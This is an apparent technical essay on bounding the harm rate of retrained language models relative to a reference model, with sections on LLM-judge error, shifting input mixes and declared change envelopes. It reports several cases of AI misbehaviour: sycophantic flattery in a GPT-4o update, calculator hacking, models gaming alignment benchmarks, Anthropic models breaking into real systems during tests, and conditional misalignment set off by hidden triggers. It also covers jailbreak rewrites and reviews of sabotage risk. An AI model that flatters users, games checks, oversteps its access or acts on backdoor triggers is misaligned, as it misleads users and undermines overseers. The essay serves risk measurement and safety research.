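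In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked how to make nitroglycerin for a bomb, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three acids. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a standard randomness setting, the lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer was about 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of about 5%. The true probability could be anywhere in this range, which spans five orders of magnitude.

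A lower limit on the reference model's risk can refute a claim that the risk is low, but cannot support it. If the operator could show that the reference causes harm in at least 3 conversations per million, the argument with a cap of 5 would fail. The method handles one prompt at a time, so it would have to be extended to show this. Nazeri and colleagues suggest using the harmful answers it finds to train the model further. This seems sensible, but it would produce a new model, and somebody would have to measure its risk again.

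### What developers publish

Most published safety results are benchmark scores or verbal judgements. OpenAI has come closest to publishing a rate per use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a certain user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, they used the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates. Their largest error was for a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 replies per 100,000 and found in 35.2.

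The rates measured after release are more useful to a reference argument than the forecasts, because they describe a model in service, but they still don't give the support assistant's operator the evidence it needs. Williams and colleagues' threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour is about 0.003% of traffic, or 30 per million replies. That is 15 times the reference risk the operator has to establish. The threshold is also a rate per reply, while the operator's limit applies to whole conversations.

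The results also give some idea of how well one model's record predicts the next one's. Assuming that no rate would change from the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. But 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the two releases, and the simulation was closer on 8 of those. An earlier model's record is clearly informative about the next model's rates, but it doesn't put a limit on them.

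Benchmark rates are harder to use. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, report results on prompts chosen because earlier models misbehaved on them. A failure rate on such prompts is weak evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The benchmarks correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as good as guessing, while the simulation did so in 12.

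For catastrophic harms, developers publish their risk judgements in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic argued that this conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This is a form of reference argument, although it includes no number for the reference risk.

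Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the current ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the report's overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

A likelihood-ratio bound cannot be applied to a risk described only in words, since five times "low" has no definite meaning. Yet words may be the most honest way to describe the risk of an event that has never happened. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the models to game the benchmarks.

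### When the reference is safe because it is not capable enough

The reason for a judgement matters as much as its wording. In METR's review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

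Even if a developer accepts this conclusion for a reference model, it does not carry over to an updated model whose outputs stay close to the reference's, because limited capability is not a measured rate of harmful outputs. Suppose the reference fails at a difficult cyberattack 300 times in a row. By the $3/n$ rule, its success rate could still be as high as 1%, and a fivefold cap would allow the updated model a rate of 5%. If the reference succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a KL bound of 1 nat on that task would allow the updated model to succeed in about 22% of attempts.

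The conclusion can also fail when the model has not changed. A model's capabilities depend partly on its tools, the time it has to work, and the skill of the people directing it. If somebody gives the reference model better software for finding security flaws, it may succeed at an attack it previously failed at. The probability of each output for a given input is unchanged, so the divergence is zero, but the risk assessment is out of date.

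If METR is right that the evidence does not rule out misalignment, a reference model might be misaligned but harmless only because it would fail at anything seriously harmful. An update that made it slightly better at planning could then greatly increase the risk. Developers retrain models mostly to make them more capable, so a bound tight enough to prevent any gain in capability would defeat the purpose of the update.

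Reasons based on limited capability also tend to stop holding as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer who relies on limited capability therefore needs to retest the updated model's capabilities, for example with the EU Code's benchmark comparison.

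### Where the premise can be met

The operator's task is much easier if the harm is common and easy to detect. If the tolerable rate of wrong refund amounts were one in 100, for example, a cap of 5 would require a reference rate of 0.2%. About 1,500 refunds with no errors would establish that rate, and a program could check each one against the company's records.

A narrow task helps because it limits what can go wrong. An assistant that chose among 200 approved replies could not invent dangerous repair advice, and a reviewer could read all 200 in an afternoon. The assistant could err only by sending the wrong reply, which is easier to count than harm in free text.

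A long service record can establish lower rates, provided the reference stays fixed while the record builds up. Suppose the support assistant's reference ran for a month and reviewers found 20 harmful conversations in 10 million. The observed rate is 2 per million, but the 95% upper limit is 2.9, so the operator would need a cap of about 3.4 instead of 5. If reviewers had found none, the limit would be 0.3 per million and the cap could be as high as 33. Products with more traffic need less time. Cursor's edit-prediction model handles more than 400 million requests a day, or over 30 million in two hours. If a failure is one that software can detect and none are found in those two hours, the upper limit on its rate is about one in 10 million.

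The strength of a large record as evidence depends on how well it was searched for failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where the company's models had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three cases in about 141,000 transcripts, but it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no others as serious.

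Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million is less than 0.01 per million. The second figure is lower mainly because the wider search included many transcripts from other kinds of work. All four incidents happened in tests from one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Neither figure would be a sound reference risk for a security agent with internet access. To estimate that risk, a developer would have to count only the sessions in which the agent could have reached a real system.

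## Can the harmful events be defined?

If the likelihood ratio is capped at $c$, then $q(E) \le c\,p(E)$ holds for any class of events $E$, but the operator still has to choose the class. It has to be a fixed set of conversations, the same for both models, and someone has to be able to decide whether a given conversation belongs to it.

These requirements are lighter than they look. The operator needs the definition only to count harmful conversations in the reference's record and to state the conclusion. It does not even have to settle the definition before retraining. Suppose customers complain, three months after an update, that the assistant pressures them into buying extended warranties, which the assessors never thought to count. The operator can search the stored conversations from the reference for this kind of pressure, work out an upper limit on its rate, and multiply by the cap.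 (The idea for the new class should not come from the stored conversations themselves. A reviewer who had read them could define a class that happened to include none of them.)

### Harmful outputs that nobody can list

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) wanted to guarantee that a chatbot built for one subject would almost never answer on another. Their method, VALID, limits the probability of each response, whatever the prompt. Adding up the limits for all forbidden responses would give a limit for the whole class. But the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, and the forbidden ones are hard to describe precisely. Emde and colleagues therefore certify a limit for the worst single response in a finite sample of forbidden ones.

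Limiting the probability of each response can leave the total probability of harmful responses almost unlimited. If a harmful answer has 20 words, and a writer could keep each word or replace it with either of two synonyms, the answer has about 3.5 billion versions. Limiting the probability of each version to one in a billion therefore puts no limit on the probability of giving the answer in some form. Emde and colleagues recommend a limit of about one in a billion for an example deployer who handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate a forbidden response once a year. That limit is enough for one particular response, but for 1,000 different responses it would allow up to about 315 a year.

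The reference argument avoids this problem because the operator can count harmful conversations in the reference's record without listing them in advance. The operator still needs a way to recognise harmful conversations, which at these volumes is usually an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs.

### Judges that make mistakes

Pinterest uses an LLM judge to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the judge's mistakes distort the estimate. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge catches a share $r$ of the violations, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless items, then

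$$\text{measured rate} = r\,\theta + f\,(1 - \theta)$$

If one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the judge wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half of its flags are false. The support assistant's harms are 500 times rarer than those violations. The table shows what different judges would report for a reference model with 20 harmful conversations in 10 million, a true rate of 2 per million.

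| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Harmful conversations missed | Correct flags | False flags | Measured rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 18 | about 10,000 | 1,002 |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 18 | 10 | 2.8 |
| none | 50% | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| none | 80% | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |

False flags make the reference look worse than it is, so they can make the safety argument fail but cannot make an unsafe system look safe. They also take fairly little work to remove. At two minutes per flag, one person could check the 10,018 flags in the top row in about two months.

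Missed harms are more dangerous. An operator who accepted the 0.4 in the bottom row as correct would consider a cap of 25 acceptable, and the updated model could then cause harm in 50 conversations per million, five times the limit. Measuring how much a judge misses is also difficult. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of harmful conversations, the operator could test it on 29 and find that it catches them all. The reference produces 29 in about 14.5 million conversations, and one person would need more than 240 years to find them without the judge's help. In practice, developers test judges on harmful examples that people wrote or provoked, and these may be easier to spot.

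There is a standard statistical correction, which solves the formula for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent correction and adds a confidence interval. The correction works well for common events, but for the judge in the top row, the operator would have to subtract roughly 1,000 per million from 1,002 per million to find a difference of 2 per million. Estimating $f$ to within about one per million would take about a billion harmless conversations with reliable labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because $r$ is then not much larger than $f$.

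Recent measurements of judge error vary a great deal:

- *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for models that take audio input, compared a judge with human reviewers on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of 186 harmful responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused a request and then gone on to discuss the topic harmlessly.
- *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found the opposite tendency in three models that it used as judges. Grok, Gemini and Fanar each missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. For Fanar, misses outnumbered false flags by between 5 and 20 to one, depending on the prompt.
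- *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at explicit harms such as violence. Different judges also often disagreed about the same text.
- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the outputs of models under attack, and their accuracy often fell close to chance. The human reviewers read only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the audit could not count the harms that judge had missed.

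*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that judges do worse on models other than the ones they were validated on. This gives the reference argument an advantage over testing each update. Anyone who tests every version with the same judge has to assume that the judge stays equally accurate as the model's style changes. With an enforced cap, the judge has to be accurate only on the reference's conversations, which stay the same, so the operator can spend months checking its verdicts.

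Some harms have no clear boundary. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to people in serious distress. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. These were hard cases, and experts would presumably agree on nearly all ordinary conversations, but a safety case with a limit of one in 100,000 depends on the hard cases.

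### Harm spread over several replies

Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* shows that a series of prompts can recover training text even when each answer is almost pure noise. In this version of the proof, the "safe" model answers every question by tossing a fair coin, so it cannot reveal anything. The other model does the same unless a user asks for a particular bit of the training data, in which case it tilts the coin slightly towards the right answer. If no answer can be more than 1.07 times as likely as under the fair coin, the tilt can make the right answer come up about 53.6% of the time. At that rate, a user who asks the same question 1,850 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99.9% of the time, and can then move on to the next bit.

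The cap in this example is far tighter than the support assistant's cap of 5, and it holds for every answer. But no single answer, a zero or a one, contains anyone's work. If the operator defined copying as a property of single answers, the rate would be zero under both models, and the inequality would be true but useless. The copying happens in the text the user assembles, so Cohen defines the harmful event over the user's finished work, after any number of prompts.

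Cohen's model is artificial, but repeated attempts also work on more ordinary models. He describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with near access-free protection. They requested images repeatedly and kept the one closest to a copyrighted image, which raised the chance of infringement from 0.40% to 13.64%. Their version of the protection differed from the original, so the result is strong evidence of a weakness but not quite proof.

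Harm can also build up without any attacker. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026, *Catching One in Five*) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one test conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, says they have just realised they are allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The sentence "Your order is confirmed" is harmless by itself, but whether it is dangerous here depends on what the customer has just said and whether the cart contains milk.

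The agent's automatic quality check was bad at catching such problems. It caught 2 of the 9 recurring faults that human reviewers found in one batch of conversations. In a larger batch, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the check caught none, so an operator who relied on it would have recorded a harm rate of zero. Much of the problem was how the check was set up. An LLM judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but its form had no category for mistakes with carts or confirmations, so it filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The final check did not use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule.

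Even a whole conversation can be too small a unit for defining a harmful event. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which a user shows signs of harmful intent in one conversation and makes an ordinary-looking request in another. An agent that uses tools can cause the same problem on its own. Exporting a customer list to a spreadsheet and creating a public link to a file may each be routine tasks, but doing both with the same file publishes the customer list.

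### Harms missing from the list

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about what the company's checks covered.

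The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran several kinds of test:

- Standard evaluations measured mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and generally looked good.
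- The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model.
- Expert testers spent time talking to it. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems. The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because people tend to say they like a model that flatters them. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

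A likelihood-ratio bound would have helped here because, unlike a longer list of tests, it would have covered sycophantic conversations even though nobody was counting them. With a cap of 5, they could have become at most five times as common as in the previous version. But that is a weak limit on a common fault. If the previous version had flattered users in 10% of conversations, the cap would have allowed 50%. A tight cap might well have blocked the changes in behaviour that OpenAI wanted from the update.

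Once OpenAI had a test for sycophancy, it could report progress. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better, according to a passage of the GPT-5 system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In October 2025, OpenAI also added emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests. It estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is common enough that testers could have been expected to find the problem.

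Outsiders can also add to the list of harmful events. In June 2026, the attorneys general of 42 US states demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). If a regulator names a new harm, a developer who kept the reference model's conversations can at least count how often it occurred in them.

### When the same words become harmful

Emde and colleagues describe a tax-advice chatbot that answers a question with "Once a year." This is correct if the customer asked how often a tax report is due, but bad advice if the customer asked how often to shower. Their method might accept the answer in both cases because its comparison model is not given the question. The reference argument can handle this case by treating the question and answer together as one event.

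Changes outside the conversation are harder to deal with. Suppose the support assistant has been telling customers, correctly, that a certain charger is safe to leave plugged in overnight. The manufacturer then discovers a fire risk and recalls the charger. The assistant gives the same answer as often as before, so the divergence is zero, but the answer is now dangerous. If one conversation in 10,000 is about that charger, the rate of harm has risen to 100 per million without any update to the assistant.

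A change in permissions can have the same effect. If the company lets the assistant issue refunds itself, rather than only draft refund instructions for staff, the same text now triggers a payment. Something similar happened in Anthropic's security tests, where commands suited to an exercise broke into real systems because of an accidental internet connection.

Dobi and colleagues judge each item by the policy in force on the day. This suits a company that wants to know what its users are seeing now, but the class of harmful events changes whenever the policy does. A reference rate measured under the old policy therefore cannot support a claim about harm under the new one. The operator can often solve this by regrading the stored conversations, for instance by counting how many recommended the recalled charger. A change in permissions may require new tests, because an agent that can act responds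 to the results of its actions.

Copyright is an easier case. The set of protected works changes constantly, and Cohen's guarantee requires a training set in which no two items derive from the same protected work. He shows that a training set that meets this condition will normally continue to meet it, because expired copyrights only make the condition easier to meet and nothing in the set can derive from a work created later. The exception is when a court or legislature extends protection to old works. Product recalls and new permissions don't follow this pattern.

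### Repairs and what they cost

Defining harm over whole interactions solves much of the problem of combination. Suppose the assistant has 2 million customers, who each hold five conversations a month with ten replies in each. The operator could treat a customer's entire month as one event. This need not require more test traffic, because the tolerable rate per customer is five times the tolerable rate per conversation. But a fivefold limit would then have to cover 50 replies instead of ten, which lowers the cap on each reply from about 1.17 to about 1.03. Harm also becomes harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues found that the automatic check caught fewer faults the more of the conversation it took to recognise them.

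The operator would also have to keep and link each customer's conversations, which raises privacy questions. To link conversations, OpenAI has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs and keeps these summaries for a limited time. In internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries are a safeguard rather than a measurement, and a reviewer could not use them to judge events that lasted longer than OpenAI keeps the summaries.

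Cohen's solution for copyright puts the limit on the trained model itself. It uses differential privacy, a kind of training that limits how much any single item can affect the result. Since the limit applies to the model, it also covers anything a user later does with it, including asking 1,850 questions about the same bit. Consider a user who would copy a given work with probability at most $\beta$ when using a model trained without it. If the training set draws on $N$ copyrighted works and the privacy parameter is $\varepsilon$, the user's real chance of copying any protected work is at most about

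$$(e^{\varepsilon} N + 1)\,\beta$$

With $\varepsilon = 5$ and 200,000 works, keeping this chance below one in ten requires a $\beta$ of about 3 in a billion. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a $\beta$ between one in a million and one in a billion, but not even the user can check this. He also considers it hopeless to prepare a suitable training set large enough for a general-purpose model, although preparing tens of thousands of items for fine-tuning might be feasible.

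To avoid relying on fine judgements, the operator can count a larger class that certainly contains all the harmful events. If $E$ lies inside a larger set $S$, then

$$q(E) \le q(S) \le c\,p(S)$$

For example, a program could count every conversation in which the assistant mentions an address, and it would miss hardly any leaks. However, $S$ has to be almost as rare as the harm itself. If the assistant confirms a delivery address in one conversation in 1,000, a cap of 5 gives a limit of 5,000 leaks per million conversations, 500 times what the operator can accept. Counting only addresses that do not appear in the customer's own account would give a much smaller class. But a program that can recognise those addresses could also block them, and the operator would then hardly need the reference argument for address leaks. The argument is most useful for harms that people can recognise with time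 and care but a live filter cannot, such as subtly dangerous repair advice.

Restricting the assistant to a narrow subject reduces the number of harms to define, but it also blocks good answers. Emde and colleagues tested this with a medical question-answering system. When they limited the probability of each forbidden response in their sample to one in 100,000, the system rejected about 15% of legitimate answers, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of one in 10 billion, the score fell to 47.7%. The restriction does not prevent harmful answers within the permitted subject. Emde and colleagues warn that the small model they use to recognise medical text may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so it could accept advice to double a dose as readily as advice to halve it.

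## Does the bound hold on the inputs that will arrive?

A developer who reports a divergence usually reports an average over a sample of inputs. For an updated model $q$ and a reference $p$, the claim is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x))\big] \le D$$

Claiming that the divergence stays below $D$ on every input is much stronger than claiming that its average does. Suppose the two models are identical on 999 inputs in 1,000 and differ by 10 nats on the remaining one, so the average is 0.01 nats. KL divergence is never negative, so with that average at most one input in 1,000 can reach 10 nats. If the reference model causes harm in 2 in a million conversations on those rare inputs, a divergence of 10 nats allows the updated model to cause harm in about 80% of them.

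An average divergence of 0.01 nats was too loose for the support assistant, but even 0.000008 nats, the average that matched a fivefold cap, allows large divergence on rare inputs. On an input that makes up one conversation in a million, the assistant could diverge by 8 nats and respond harmfully about two-thirds of the time. This would add less than one harmful conversation per million in ordinary traffic, but someone who knew the input could send it repeatedly to get harmful responses.

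Averaging a likelihood-ratio cap causes a similar problem. Suppose an update changes nothing on 999 of every 1,000 inputs but can make outputs up to 4,001 times as likely on the remaining one, so that the average cap is 5. If the reference's overall risk is 2 per million and all of it comes from that one kind of input, the reference causes harm in 0.2% of conversations with that input. The update could raise that rate to 100%, which would bring the overall risk to 1,000 per million.

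A cap that holds on every input is far more useful, because the event bound then holds for any mix of inputs, even one the operator did not predict. But the bound is a multiple of the reference's rate of harm on that same mix, and old test results may not give that rate.

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) try to improve on averages by limiting, during fine-tuning, the share of safety examples on which a given safe answer loses more than a set amount of log-probability. In their main experiments, at most 5% of examples may lose more than 0.1 nats, which is about a 10% fall in the answer's probability. Training needs a limit that changes gradually, so they replace the share with an upper estimate. With their settings, this limits the average loss to 0.005 nats, counting gains as zero, so gains on easy examples cannot offset losses on hard ones. However, the limit covers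 5,000 safety examples, not live traffic, and one example in 20 is a very large allowance for a safety case.

### Inputs that people look for

People who want to misuse the assistant choose their inputs deliberately. Even a random search would find a one-in-a-thousand weakness within 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time, and someone who keeps the wordings that nearly work should find it sooner. If an attacker has planted a trigger that no customer would type, such as a string of random characters, the average over customers' conversations gives it no weight.

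Triggers can also arise by accident. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies, including mixing the bad examples with good ones. The remedies worked on standard test questions, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the bad training data.

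One version of GPT-4o, trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt requested answers to the same questions as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. If one customer in 10,000 sent such a prompt, these prompts would add about 22 misaligned answers per million, more than twice the operator's limit for harm. Another model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It responded normally to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip.

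Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation still misbehaved when a prompt contained code-related cues. An operator who compared such a model with its predecessor on ordinary questions would mostly measure harmless changes in wording.

### The reference's rate on the same inputs

A tight cap on every input does not help if the reference behaves badly on the new inputs. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave models harmful requests in their original form and in 20 rewritten styles. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the originals and with 91.5% of the requests in the most effective style. Multiplying 13.1% by a cap of 5 gives a limit of about 66%, which the model exceeds in that style without any update.

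Reliability engineers call the mix of inputs a system receives in use its operational profile. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) writes that one of the main problems with reliability testing is that a result applies only to a particular profile. He rescales the bound according to how much more or less often each segment of the program's code runs under the new profile. A language model has no obvious counterpart to those segments.

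Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, address the case where the share of tests for each class of input differs from the class's share in use. For a clean test record, the $3/n$ rule gives a simple version of such a bound. If class $i$ had $n_i$ tests and makes up a share $w_i$ of live traffic, the worst case puts all the remaining risk in the class with the fewest tests for its share, and the 95% upper limit is approximately

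$$3 \, \max_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}$$

Suppose the operator tested the reference on 1.5 million conversations without finding harm, and one in 1,000 of them concerned electrical repairs. The limit on the reference's harm rate is then 2 per million. The operator later starts selling repair kits, and the share of conversations about repairs rises to one in 100. Only 1,500 tests covered repairs, so the limit rises to 20 per million, and with a fivefold cap the updated model's limit is 100 per million. The operator can restore the original limit by testing about 13,500 more repair conversations without finding harm, far fewer than repeating the whole assessment would take. This works only if the operator notices the change and the new repair questions resemble the old ones.

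### Changes outside a declared region

Usama and Qadir offer the most detailed evidence on where updates change behaviour. Before training, the developer describes a region of inputs in which the update should act, called a declared change envelope, and publishes a hash of the description. After training, the developer compares the old and new models on traffic outside the region, and the share of decisions that differ is the leakage. The developer has to fix the region in advance, since otherwise it could draw the boundary around whatever changed. The region's size also matters, because a region that covered all inputs would have no leakage however much the model's behaviour changed.

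The main traffic was 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, and a model's decision was the answer letter it scored highest. One update trained models on medical questions and another on legal questions. A third, called the policy update, trained them to classify science and technology news as business. Across the models tested, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions these updates changed were inside the declared region. The table gives results for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without anchoring.

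| Model and update | Changed decisions inside the region | Leakage | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, policy | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama, policy | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed much of this. The medical update to Qwen raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 percentage points, even though 7.7% of those decisions switched between right and wrong. The policy update leaked so much partly because the news questions always listed their options in the same order, and the model learned to choose C where it would have chosen D, whatever the subject. Shuffling the options cut Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

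Leakage closely tracked average KL divergence outside the region (a rank correlation of 0.94 across 256 variants). Usama and Qadir also derive that if the old model's two most likely answers to an input differ in probability by $g$, the decision can change only when the divergence on that input is at least $g^2/2$. For example, if the old model gave its preferred answer 60% and the runner-up 30%, the divergence would have to be at least 0.045 nats for the decision to change.

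Counting the inputs that meet this condition gives an upper limit on leakage, which was never more than 4.6 times the true leakage. A limit based on the average divergence was typically 8 times too high, and for 53 variants it was 100% or more. Variants with similar average divergences, between 0.01 and 0.03 nats, leaked anywhere from 1.4% to 5.2%. So even for common changes, it helps to know which inputs the divergence falls on.

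Their KL divergence averages over the old model's answers, which is the opposite direction from the one in the reference argument. The difference matters little when counting changed letters, but it would matter for rare harm, which their direction limits much less tightly.

#### What anchoring achieved

Usama and Qadir's form of anchoring penalises divergence from the old model on unlabelled prompts from ordinary traffic. In the table, it cut leakage by a factor of 3 to 14, though part of the gain for the policy update came from removing the confusion about letters. The prompts had to match the traffic's format, but their subject mattered less. When Usama and Qadir anchored on one group of domains with a strong penalty and tested on another, seven of eight runs still passed a test for leakage below 5%.

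Penalties on other inputs did worse. A KL penalty on general chat text barely helped. A penalty on the training prompts left leakage of 4.2% to 7.5%. Making that penalty ten times stronger brought leakage low enough to certify, but removed almost all of the intended policy change. Anchoring kept that change but reduced Qwen's small medical improvement. Anchored versions of Mistral-7B, from a third model family, did not pass reliably.

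To certify that leakage is below a limit, an operator runs both models on fresh traffic until the update passes a statistical test. The test has to allow for repeated checking. In a simulation with a 2% limit, an operator who recalculated an ordinary confidence bound every five samples wrongly certified a third of the updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit. With a suitable test and a 5% limit, anchored versions of all six updates in the table passed after 200 to 1,750 samples, and none of the unanchored versions passed. The anchored medical and policy versions that passed had a penalty ten times as strong as the ones in the table.

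Much lower limits require many more samples. Certifying a limit of 2% takes at least 149 samples with any valid method, even if nothing has changed, and by the same formula a limit of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Tiny numerical differences are a more basic obstacle. They changed 0.4% to 1.2% of the same model's decisions when it was run again with a different batch size (the number of questions processed together). Certificates much below 1% are out of reach until developers remove this noise.

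An average can also hide a group of inputs for which the update has completely changed the model's answers. Usama and Qadir trained models on 400 false facts, with anchoring, and measured leakage of 5.3% for Qwen and 7.3% for Llama. But on questions about related facts, where the answers should have stayed the same, 89% to 90% of them changed. They recommend declaring and certifying important groups separately, which again requires the developer to know which groups are important.

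#### Open-ended chat

The method did not work on ordinary conversation. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 chat prompts and had another model judge whether each reply kept substantially the same content. Changing only the batch size altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's replies and 11.4% of Llama's. Unanchored updates altered 40% to 51%, and anchored ones 23% to 40%. No version could be certified even at 10%.

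Part of the difficulty comes from comparing single replies, because one different token early in a long answer can change everything after it, even when the two models' probabilities are almost the same. A likelihood ratio compares the probabilities directly, so it should be less affected. But operators cannot yet use counts of changed replies to show that an assistant still gives the same advice.

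Leakage also measures any change outside the region, whether or not it is harmful, so it counts corrections there against the update and leaves out harmful changes inside the region. On 720 unsafe prompts, the medical update changed 1.4% to 2.1% of decisions about whether to refuse, some towards refusal and some away from it, and anchoring made no measurable difference. Usama and Qadir say the main risk of their method is that people will read "certified" as "safe".

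### Divergence measured in another format

A developer can also measure divergence on the right requests but under conditions that differ from deployment. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. They trained it with a system prompt that told it to refuse, then removed the prompt for the final tests because users of an open model may not include it. One of their methods was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty towards the starting model. The logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats, and the rate of unsafe responses in plain chat fell only from 15.4% to 15.2%.

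Latif and colleagues explain why the small divergence does not show that the behaviour stayed stable. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the unsafe rate only for the prompts and context in which the divergence was measured. They computed the divergence penalty with the system prompt in place, so it puts no limit on chat without that prompt, where the rate could have changed much more. The logged figure is also an average per token. Replies were about 750 to 800 tokens long, so the divergence of a whole reply could have been around 1.5 nats, at which Pinsker's inequality would allow the unsafe rate to change by up to 87 percentage points.

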